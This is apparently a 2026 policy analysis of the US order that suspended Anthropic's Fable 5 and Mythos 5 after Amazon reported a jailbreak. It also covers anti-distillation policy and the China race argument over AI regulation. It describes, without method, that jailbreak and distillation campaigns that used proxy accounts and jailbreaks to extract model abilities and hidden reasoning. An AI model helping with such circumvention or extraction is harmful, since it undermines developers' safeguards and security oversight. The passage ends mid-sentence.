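A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But an administration official said in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. Both accounts can be true only if officials changed their minds or the official meant a request made after the launch.

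On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). It is unclear whether the government had asked Amazon to test the model. Amazon was Anthropic's largest investor, with a stake of about $13 billion, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

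Officials contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, wrote that the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had heard nothing earlier about a national security threat. Both accounts could be true, since a company that thought the problem minor might well refuse to withdraw its newest product at such short notice.

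Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story, quotes its main requirement, that Anthropic apply for a licence before exporting or transferring the models "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if the company did not comply.

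If using a model counts as exporting it, the order's literal wording covered even an American using Fable 5 in Paris, because the answers would go to a foreign destination. Late that night Anthropic switched off both models for every customer and left its other models running.

### The return and its conditions

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials in Washington on 15 June. Co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick, while Amodei kept a low profile to reduce friction, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

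On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. He also exempted the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, Mayer Brown reports, but did not relax the restrictions on Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers began regaining access to Fable 5 the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

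By then Anthropic had trained a new filter. The company said it blocked the technique Amazon had reported in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless programming requests. Anthropic also made four commitments:

- to give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards;
- to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks and misuse;
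- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- to work with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for the industry.

The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reported that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to these commitments. Anthropic presented them as its own promises rather than licence terms, so it is unclear what would happen if it broke one, though Commerce could presumably send another letter. Anthropic also said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government over its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over who used the stronger model after lifting the order.

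### How serious was the jailbreak?

Rozenshtein reports that Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the company had seen a demonstration that found a small number of minor flaws, all already known. On 30 June the company added that Fable 5 had, in one case, written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which its first statement had not mentioned.

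Anthropic then compared Fable 5 with less capable models. Many could find the same flaws, and all eight that Anthropic tried on the exploit produced the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7, made by Moonshot in China. If Anthropic's results are right, Chinese hackers could already do everything in Amazon's report with a Chinese model.

But the comparison covers only what Amazon's researchers tried. Officials could reasonably worry that a variation on the jailbreak would unlock abilities that weaker models lack. Anthropic also had an interest in making the jailbreak look minor. It said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is reassuring, although the account is Anthropic's rather than CAISI's.

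The government had to act before most of this evidence existed. Anthropic published its fuller comparison 18 days after the order, and AI companies had no agreed scale for judging how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker still has to do and how easily others could find it. Without such a scale on 12 June, officials had a fair case for a short pause while they checked, but it is less clear why the pause should have depended on users' nationality.

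### What China had to do with it

In his letter, Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, Reuters reported. The regulation he used requires only an unacceptable risk, so the letter is not evidence that anyone in China had used the models.

The claim that a China-linked group had already gained access comes from one unnamed source, who told Albergotti that this suspicion was one reason for the order. Albergotti could not establish how the White House had learned of it. The article describes a model launched in April, so the suspicion may have concerned Mythos Preview rather than either model in the order. Nolan's summary in Fortune said that Semafor had reported a suspicion that the group used Amazon's jailbreak, but Albergotti's article does not link the group to the jailbreak.

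Anthropic replied that the White House never raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. This does not contradict Albergotti's source, because officials may have had suspicions they did not share. Sacks said the reasons for the order were the jailbreak and Amodei's refusal to fix it. He spoke on the record, unlike most of the officials who talked to reporters, but he had often clashed with Anthropic and was defending the administration's decision.

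Two days later the Washington Post added another explanation. According to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*, two unnamed White House officials told the Post they had been considering controls for weeks. They said they had lost confidence in Anthropic's management after it was slow to name the organisations it had added to Project Glasswing, including the South Korean carrier they distrusted. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, who owns the Post, is also Amazon's executive chairman. The Post's account makes Amazon's warning look less decisive because it blames Anthropic's management. This is a reason to treat the account with caution, but it is not evidence that Bezos influenced it.

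All three large Korean carriers denied involvement. LG Uplus, the one that uses Huawei equipment, said it had never applied for access. Wired then identified the carrier as SK Telecom. According to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*, the White House had not threatened export controls when it asked Anthropic to remove the carrier. SK Telecom lost its access days before the order, so the order cannot have been meant to end that access, though the access may have made officials quicker to distrust Anthropic.

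The unnamed "China-linked group" may have been SK Telecom, though this is only an inference from what officials suspected about the carrier. If so, Anthropic had granted the suspicious access itself and then withdrawn it, which would be much less alarming than a break-in by Chinese spies.

Amazon reported a jailbreak, the White House had earlier objected to SK Telecom, and Lutnick cited a risk of foreign military use. No public evidence shows that Chinese access to either model prompted the order. The way the dispute ended also suggests that the jailbreak mattered most, because Anthropic changed a filter and made promises about testing, neither of which limited who could open an account.

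If Moonshot used Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, as US security agencies later said, it must have collected the model's answers in the few days before the shutdown or soon after the government let the model return. Fixing the jailbreak would not have prevented this, since distillation can use ordinary answers.

### Could Anthropic sort its users by nationality?

To keep Fable 5 running for Americans, Anthropic would have had to know each user's citizenship or immigration status. It said it had no reliable way to check this in real time. ISACA's *When Intelligence Becomes a Controlled Capability* notes that restricting a service by location is simpler. An internet address gives some indication of where a user is, but a French student in Boston and an American down the hall may share one.

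Business customers make the problem worse. If a hospital in Texas built a records system on Fable 5, Anthropic could see the hospital's account, but not whether the nurse making a request had a green card or a work visa. The hospital would have to check its staff's immigration status and block some of them. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls.

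With several months' notice, Anthropic could probably have built identity checks for at least some customers. Defence contractors often already check their employees' status to comply with other export rules. But the order took effect immediately, and a single mistake could have exposed Anthropic to penalties.

On 26 June, Commerce moved away from sorting people by nationality when it exempted the foreign employees of trusted partners. Their access now depended only on whether Commerce trusted the organisation. This test is much more practical for a model with a hundred or two hundred institutional customers, but it would be of little use for one with hundreds of millions of individual users.

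### Why the order covered every country

BIS had defended the worldwide scope of the 2025 rule by pointing to Chinese companies that bought chips through subsidiaries abroad. Similar reasoning could apply to Fable 5, since Chinese users reach Claude through resellers and VPNs. A ban on China alone would have added little, because Anthropic already refused to serve people in China or Chinese-owned companies. But a worldwide requirement can still include exceptions for allies, as the 2025 rule did.

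| | 2025 rule | June 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Weights of closed models above the computing threshold | Two Anthropic models, including hosted use |
| Allies | 18 places could use an exception | No exception for any country |
| Ordinary users | Unaffected | Foreign users needed a licensed supplier |
| Time to prepare | About four months | None |
| Reasons | Published in detail | A confidential letter, later leaked |

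A better explanation may be that officials wanted Fable 5 off the market until Anthropic fixed it, and export law was the quickest tool they had. The official who spoke to Axios said the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. That concern applies to attackers of any nationality. Export law gave Commerce no obvious way to stop Americans from using an American product, but a ban on foreigners had the same effect because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones.

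If Anthropic had been able to tell American users from foreign ones, the order would still not have addressed misuse of the jailbreak or Chinese access very well. An American criminal or a Chinese agent with a stolen American identity could have kept using the jailbreak, while a British hospital would have lost access to the model.

### Is answering a question an export?

Lutnick relied on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which covers interim controls on emerging technologies, and on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which covers military intelligence. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the first of these powers before. To justify the whole order, Commerce would have had to defend three claims:

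1. The models are items that export law covers.
2. Letting a foreigner use them is an export or a release of technology.
3. The risk of military intelligence use justifies a licence requirement for everyone.

Under export law, "technology" must relate to some other product, and Mayer Brown says Lutnick did not identify one. The regulations list "models" as a form technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, long before models like Claude. Commerce's best reply is that Congress gave it power over emerging technologies because existing lists go out of date.

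In the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026), two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked whether Commerce had consulted other agencies and given public notice before identifying a technology for control, as they said the Act required. They also asked what evidence Commerce had and whether it had tested rival models by the same standard.

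The claim about hosted use is the weakest, because it conflicts with BIS's opinions on cloud computing from 2009, 2011 and 2014. According to Harvard Law Review, BIS also explained in 2016 that "potential access" to technology is not a release, because a release must reveal something about the technology itself. Someone who asks Fable 5 for a recipe learns nothing about its weights or code. Rozenshtein's theory that a dangerous answer could itself be controlled technology avoids this problem, but Lutnick restricted whole models rather than particular kinds of answer.

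Mayer Brown also sees the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January, as a sign that Commerce needed new authority. This supports the critics but is not conclusive, since Congress sometimes passes a law to confirm a power an agency may already have.

Commerce has a stronger case on risk. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But the regulation concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, and the firm found no precedent for using it against every foreign person. A judge could accept the finding about China and still question whether it justified including Canada.

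The order's legal basis was strongest for foreign employees at Anthropic who handled model weights, but applying it to them could also do the most practical harm. According to the Harvard Law Review, access to weights is probably a release of technology, so Commerce could plausibly require licences for these employees. Rozenshtein warned that this might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the safeguards.

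Treasury's sanctions power may not be a better fit than export licences for restricting access to chatbots. Existing sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but the law behind them does not allow the government to restrict "informational materials", and a chatbot's answers may qualify.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order, arguing that the government had exceeded its export powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Commerce lifted the order a week later, which removed the company's most urgent reason for suing. On the arguments made so far, Legion had the better case about hosted use, though a court might have been reluctant to second-guess the government on national security.

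### What the critics said and how officials answered

More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, some from Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government on 14 June to lift the restrictions. They wrote that models like Mythos are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but not "uniquely good". CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, argued that the order had hurt network defenders more than the attackers it was meant to stop. Mythos 5's users were vetted defenders, so they did lose a tool. It is unclear how much the loss hurt them, since they had the model for only three days before the shutdown and could still use other models.

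Politicians in allied countries worried less about the jailbreak than about their dependence on the United States. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, said that sovereignty now had more to do with "code than cannons". The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and said that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it, which was much the same argument American officials had made about Huawei.

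The order also undercut the US policy of exporting AI to allies. Trump had created a programme in July 2025 to sell them complete packages of chips, software and models, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). A foreign government considering such a package now had to take into account that Washington might switch off part of it at short notice.

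Investors had a similar problem. Anthropic had recently filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and its latest valuation was above $900 billion. Prospective buyers had just learned that the government could take the company's best product off the market within hours and without published criteria. The four House members listed investors among those the precedent could harm.

Some critics suspected a personal motive. The Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year, after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to "applying export controls selectively on a disfavored firm". Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, called the order "simply cartoonish" and could not tell whether it was aimed at Anthropic or reflected extreme caution about security.

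Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made that denial less convincing by celebrating the order and saying it vindicated the Pentagon's decision to throw Anthropic out. But the government also pressed OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners initially, which suggests officials were worried about powerful models in general, even if hostility to Anthropic made them quicker to act.

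Officials told Politico that the controls were a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken officials' request seriously enough. Other officials said they had singled out Anthropic because no other model on the market was as capable as Mythos. That is a reasonable answer to the charge of favouritism if the danger came from Mythos's special abilities, but it does not explain why Amazon's report justified the order when, according to Anthropic, the report showed nothing that weaker models couldn't do.

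Officials had a weaker answer to complaints about the lack of criteria. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish technical limits in a category it keeps for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know in advance what might require a licence. Commerce would still need to show that it can require a licence for a model that never leaves an American server.

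## Penalties, information sharing and customer checks aimed at distillation

The June 2026 export order restricted an American company, but most of Washington's proposals on distillation target the Chinese companies that collect answers from American models, or the resellers who supply them with accounts. By early December the White House had issued a memo and members of Congress had written at least three bills, but no Chinese company was known to have faced a government penalty for distilling an American model.

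### The White House memo of April 2026

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent the heads of federal departments and agencies a memo known as NSTM-4, whose title refers to "adversarial distillation". He described tactics that ordinary users of distillation, such as developers distilling their own models, do not need. Asia Times quotes him as writing that the campaigns used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts to evade detection" and jailbreaks "to expose proprietary information".

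Kratsios made four commitments, going by Bloomberg's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model ‘Exploitation’ by Chinese Rivals* (2026) and The Next Web:

- to share intelligence about foreign campaigns with American AI companies;
- to encourage those companies to share more information with one another;
- to help them detect attempts to extract their models' abilities;
- to explore ways of holding the culprits to account.

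Only the last commitment in Kratsios's memo could lead to a penalty, and he promised only to explore it. The headline of AP's *Trump Administration Vows Crackdown on Chinese Companies 'Exploiting' AI Models* (2026) suggested tougher action. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, argued that the memo needed specific accountability measures and a policy on the link between distillation and chips.

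The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Kratsios also conceded that the copies don't have the full abilities of the originals. A partial copy can still be valuable if it is good at what its maker wanted, such as writing software. The article also describes foreigners as "cracking into" American networks, which is misleading because the people Kratsios described came in through accounts, and better firewalls would not have kept them out.

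### What H.R. 8283 would do

Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later, the day before Kratsios issued the memo, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). The vote was 43 to 0, as The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) records. In June, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) proposed adding the text to the annual defence bill. The details below come from that version.

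The central term, "model extraction attack", means taking a closed American model's abilities without authorisation to build or improve another model. The attacker must also have bypassed access controls such as a country block, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid training another model on the outputs. The definition excludes training that follows the owner's terms.

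Since breaking the terms is enough, what counts as an attack would depend partly on each developer's contract. If Anthropic dropped its ban on training competing models, the same queries from an honest account would no longer count as an attack. That gives a private company unusual influence over who may face sanctions. Supporters could answer that trespass also depends on the owner's permission.

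The definition also makes any foreign organisation that carries out such an attack an "entity of concern", Chinese or not. A French start-up that trained a rival to Claude on Claude's answers could therefore join MiniMax on the public list, while an American start-up that did the same probably could not. CNAS's definition, which covers only foreign adversaries and their companies, better fits the stated security concern.

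Outsiders can't see what a Chinese laboratory puts in its training data, so the bill would let officials infer the purpose of queries from circumstances such as their volume and pattern, a focus on particular abilities, coordinated accounts, and timing that matches another model's development. This approach is sensible but could mislead officials, because a foreign AI company whose engineers use Claude as a programming assistant would also send many queries about code, and more of them as its own launch approached.

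A separate category covers resellers, defined as foreign entities that knowingly provide accounts to entities of concern barred by location rules. Huizenga included an exception for services that help people in China reach the internet to express themselves freely. Without it, the category might have covered the makers of ordinary VPNs.

If the bill became law, the Commerce Department would have 180 days to work out who was extracting American models and who was selling them accounts. It would also have to estimate the number of attempts over the previous two years, compare ways of detecting them, identify any foreign government agencies that helped, and draw up a strategy for working with allies. A government estimate of the total would be useful because the published figures come from individual companies. But developers would take part voluntarily, so Commerce's information might still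 be incomplete.

Commerce would then publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" naming people and organisations that had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. It could not publish a developer's confidential information without permission, so the account records used to list a company might stay secret.

Within 210 days of enactment, a committee of government agencies would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List. The vote would cover only attacks that take place after Commerce finishes its assessment. If Commerce used all 180 days allowed for the assessment, the first vote would cover at most 30 days of conduct. The bill would not require a vote on the campaigns that Anthropic described in February 2026. Limiting the vote to later attacks would give companies a chance to stop, and BIS can already list a company without the bill.

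The president could also freeze offenders' property in the United States and ban Americans from dealing in it. Those sanctions could apply to the earlier campaigns, but the president would not have to impose them.

FDD Action (2026) supports the bill and says it would close a loophole in chip controls, because Chinese companies can distil American models "instead of training their own". This overstates the difference, because distillation also involves training a model, which requires chips.

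### Where the bills stand

The Lobby's tracker shows no House vote on H.R. 8283 since the committee approved it. The defence bill was a promising route because Congress passes one every year. On 8 December a senior House Republican released its text, which is more than 4,000 pages long. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names three export control bills in it, all on chips or chipmaking equipment. Neither The Business Times nor Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, mentions Huizenga's proposal, so it is unclear whether any of it survived.

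The US Senate's *BLADE Act* (2026), short for Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts, is a similar proposal published in August. Its opening section and Huizenga's text both mistakenly list model weights and architectures among the things people acquire through extraction attacks. Collecting a model's answers normally gives the collector neither, and officials who confuse distillation with the theft of weights might choose the wrong defence.

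A more modest bipartisan bill from October would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, develop guidance on distillation attacks. The government would also bring companies together to discuss cyber defence (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*). Guidance would help smaller developers most, since they are less likely to have staff who can recognise a campaign to collect a model's outputs.

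### Extending export controls to the cloud

The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, concerns access to computing power more than access to models' answers. It would let BIS require licences for remote access to controlled items and penalise unlicensed access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). A Chinese company could then need a licence to rent controlled American chips to train a model on Claude's answers.

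The US Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* could affect access to Claude. The House text covers remote access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis". If the Bureau of Industry and Security applied that to hosted models, the reference to negligence could give developers a strong reason to find out who their customers are.

After the House passed the bill in January, it went to the Senate Banking Committee, Latham & Watkins reported. Senators Dave McCormick, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, had already introduced a companion bill in December 2025. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports the idea but finds the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure too narrow.

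Part of what the bill aims to do may now become law through the December defence bill. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under Biden, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the defence bill would make Commerce require licences for remote access to AI chips. The November chip rule already restricts some of this access, but Commerce could rescind that rule more easily than a statutory requirement.

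### Comparing the options

| Measure | What has to work | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List or sanctions | Officials identify the company, and it has something to lose in the United States | BIS can list companies now; H.R. 8283 would require a vote |
| Criminal case | Prosecutors prove who ran the accounts and get them into court | No known distillation case |
| Identity checks | Collectors struggle to borrow or fake identities | Left to each developer |
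| Sharing account data | Rival developers recognise the same collector | Under way among American developers, with White House support |
| Chip controls | Officials can trace who uses the chips | November rule in force; Congress considering more |

Identity checks are the most direct response to fake accounts, but a developer has to decide when to ask for documents. If it asked only after 1,000 exchanges, a typical account in Anthropic's February report would never have reached the limit, since those accounts averaged about 670. If it asked after 500, it would also ask many ordinary programmers for documents. A reseller could respond by opening more accounts or paying people in other countries to lend their names.

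Checks would still make collecting answers more expensive. At a hypothetical price of $50 per borrowed identity, 24,000 accounts would cost $1.2 million. A large company could pay that if the answers were valuable enough, but a small reseller might not. Checking heavy business users, who already sign contracts and pay invoices, would be less of a burden than requiring passports from everyone and could catch some of the largest collectors.

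### Why rivals might share data, and the risks

Someone who collects model outputs for distillation can look unremarkable to each company by spreading requests across Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. If the companies share technical clues, such as payment patterns and internet addresses, they can discover that the requests are connected.

Sharing information can also reduce false alarms. If 1,000 of a million customers were collectors, a detector that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 900 collectors and 9,990 innocent customers, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts would belong to collectors. If a second company's equally good detector made independent mistakes about the same customers, about 89% of the accounts flagged by both would belong to collectors.

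In practice, developers would make some of the same mistakes. A firm that tests AI models, for example, sends each one thousands of difficult questions and might look suspicious to every developer. If the developers shared a blacklist, the firm could lose access to every leading American model. Each company should therefore treat a rival's warning as a reason to investigate rather than as proof, and flagged customers should be able to appeal.

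Companies can protect privacy more easily if they share clues about accounts but not conversations. Prompts may contain medical details or unpublished code, and few customers would expect a rival developer to see them. But clues such as payment details can also identify innocent people, so companies would need to limit what they share and how long they keep it.

Cooperation between developers to stop distillation also raises a competition problem. American developers have worked together against unauthorised distillation through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Fudan University scholars see this, alongside the White House memo, as coordinated action driven partly by unease about China's open models. When competitors jointly refuse to serve a customer, they can also raise concerns under American antitrust law. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014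 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. That gives some reassurance to companies that share signs of fraud, but less to those that agree on which customers to cut off.

H.R. 8283 would set up a confidential channel for developers to send information to the Commerce Department. This would avoid some of the antitrust difficulty, since the government rather than competitors would receive the information. It would help developers less than direct sharing would, unless Commerce promptly passed warnings back to them.

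### Attribution and retaliation

A developer can close a suspicious account without knowing who is behind it, and can restore it the next day if the closure was a mistake. Sanctions require officials to name a company, and the harm from a mistake is much harder to undo. Attribution is especially difficult when a laboratory buys access through a reseller, because IP addresses may lead only to the reseller.

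Officials can combine several developers' records with intelligence that no developer has, and H.R. 8283 would allow a classified annex to the Commerce Department's report. Secret evidence may persuade Congress, but it does little to persuade allied governments that cannot see it or to help a wrongly accused company defend itself.

A criminal case would face a stricter test, because prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt who did what. The United States also has no extradition treaty with China, so charges might stop an engineer from travelling to a conference abroad but would be unlikely to end a distillation campaign. They would be more useful against a reseller with staff or money in the United States.

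The effects of listing would vary by company. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, before the distillation accusations against it, and has continued to release strong models. Financial sanctions could do more damage to a company that sells to Americans or wants American investors, but they would also hurt some of its American customers.

China could also retaliate. In September 2025, BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. Ten days later, Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met that October, both governments suspended their measures for a year. H.R. 8283 uses the same 50% ownership test for affiliates. China may not react as strongly to a penalty on one AI laboratory, but retaliation could still hurt American manufacturers.

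Supporters of penalties reasonably reply that companies have little reason to stop opening fake accounts if the only consequence is losing them. One sponsor of the October bill told Johnson that staying ahead is "incredibly expensive" for American developers, and that distillation attacks reward stealing over innovation. The deterrent would be more convincing if officials said in advance what conduct would lead to a penalty and how a company could have it lifted.

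### What developers' own defences achieved

American companies acted without waiting for Congress. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic introduced a feature called "preserved thinking", which restricts customers from altering the record of a conversation. Altering the record could help someone trick a model into revealing reasoning that is normally hidden. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models.

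These defences may already be having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Zhipu had missed its November target for releasing GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation and said the November chip rule could push the release into 2027.

This is the best public evidence that anti-distillation measures have slowed a Chinese model, but it comes from one anonymous source, and companies often miss deadlines for several reasons. On 23 November, Zhipu also released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it said matched much larger ones. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* makes the outlook sound worse than Zhipu's recent releases suggest.

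Moonshot expects losing chips to have a larger effect. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that the time between its major models could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Chip controls have a practical advantage because officials don't have to prove whose model a company distilled. The controls also hold back Chinese developers that never distilled an American model.

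### How diplomacy affected the pace

Kratsios issued the memo three weeks before a Trump–Xi summit planned for 14 May, The Next Web noted. The White House publicly accused organisations in China despite the approaching summit, though the memo imposed no penalties.

Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) reported that Chinese officials defended distillation at the Chengdu talks in July and made no concrete commitments. So the two governments still disagreed about what counted as theft.

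Public accusations became more specific that month. A White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Five days later, the state newspaper China Daily published *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). Beijing had also denounced a move in Congress to add three chip measures to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

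In September, US security agencies named six Chinese companies and called their tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, 2026, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*). Zhou found that by mid-October the government had still not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation.

Diplomatic caution could explain the lack of penalties, but it did not stop Washington from restricting chips. The administration announced the new chip rule on 16 November, two days before the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen where Trump and Xi were due to meet, and the rule took effect on the summit's second day. Officials may have held back from sanctioning laboratories because American companies use the laboratories' models, because the evidence was secret, or because they expected chip controls to work better. Public accounts do not establish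 which reason mattered most.

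## The China argument for and against regulating AI at home

Opponents and supporters of AI regulation in the United States both cite China in their arguments. Opponents fear that safety rules would make American developers lose their lead. Supporters reply that if models are valuable enough to keep from China, the companies that build them should have to protect and test them. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that keeping chips and models from China would let American developers slow down safely.

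### The race argument

The argument against regulation has four steps:

1. Safety rules slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers do not slow down.
3. The American lead therefore shrinks.
4. A smaller lead leaves the United States less secure.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, Leavy (2026) used the China argument against Amodei's proposals and sided with President Trump, who had been posting about the need to win.

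Some rules would slow AI developers more than others. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the safety testing in bills then under discussion would add about 0.1% to the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told the blog that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested a total of 1%. Outside audits and location checks on chips might add another 1%.

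Suppose a 1% cost slowed American progress by 1%, although cost and delay are not the same thing. The table compares that delay with some longer ones. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing asked developers to give the government a month with advanced models before release. An earlier draft asked for 90 days, but the White House dropped it after companies complained of overregulation, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The six weeks in the table is how long Anthropic chose to delay training its next model in November.

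| Measure | Time lost, at most | Share of a seven-month lead |
|---|---:|---:|
| Progress 1% slower for a year | 4 days | 2% |
| A month of government access before release | 30 days | 14% |
| Six-week delay to training | 42 days | 20% |
| 90 days of government access before release | 90 days | 42% |

A wait before release sets a developer back less than it appears to. The developer can keep working while officials test the model, and Chinese companies can't collect answers from an unreleased model. The delays also don't accumulate, so if every model comes out 30 days late, the tenth is still only 30 days late. Delays would accumulate if research slowed or if developers had to wait before training each new model.

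Safety failures also cause delays. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, writes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back weeks to months. A rule that prevented one such setback could save at least as much time as compliance took, though a careful company could avoid the setback without a rule.

So the race argument is weak against testing and reporting, and much stronger against a power to halt training for months.

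### Do Chinese developers face rules?

Chinese developers are regulated too. Since August 2023, the government's interim measures on generative AI have required companies offering such services to the Chinese public to keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Many must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

Much of the purpose of these rules is to control what a chatbot tells the public, and they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to people in mainland China. They therefore differ from the rules American safety advocates want. Complying with them may take up a Chinese developer's staff and time without making its model any less useful to a hacker.

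The argument against regulation can hold even if China regulates AI, as long as Beijing would not slow its developers because Washington had slowed American ones. That assumption is plausible, but Chinese companies might slow anyway if they depend on learning from American models' answers, since a slower American frontier would give them less to learn from. *America First*, an essay on coordination between American laboratories, suggests that pacing at home could therefore slow open models elsewhere and preserve the American lead. The essay describes this idea as speculative, and nobody has measured the dependence well enough to test it.

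### The fight over state laws

The race argument had its first big test in a dispute over who should regulate AI, not how strictly. Congress had passed no general AI law, so states wrote their own. In 2025, 38 states enacted or adopted about 100 measures, according to ASIS International's *Trump Signs AI EO*.

In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year ban on state AI laws to a large tax and spending bill. Supporters argued that fifty sets of rules would slow American companies in a race with China. More than 100 organisations, officials and policy experts opposed the ban, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Nearly all of the Senate's China hawks voted for removal, including Ted Cruz, who had championed the ban. A senator could want to beat China and still refuse to block state laws protecting children or consumers when no federal law would replace them.

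On 11 December 2025, Trump acted without Congress and signed Executive Order 14365, published by the White House as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In it he wrote that the country was "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and that American companies had to be free of "cumbersome regulation" to win. The order does not name China, but Trump wrote elsewhere that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race".

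He also gave three reasons that have little to do with China. He wrote that differing state laws are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups, and that some states regulate business beyond their borders. His other reason was that some states force developers to build "ideological bias" into models, and he cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example.

A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so Trump used indirect methods:

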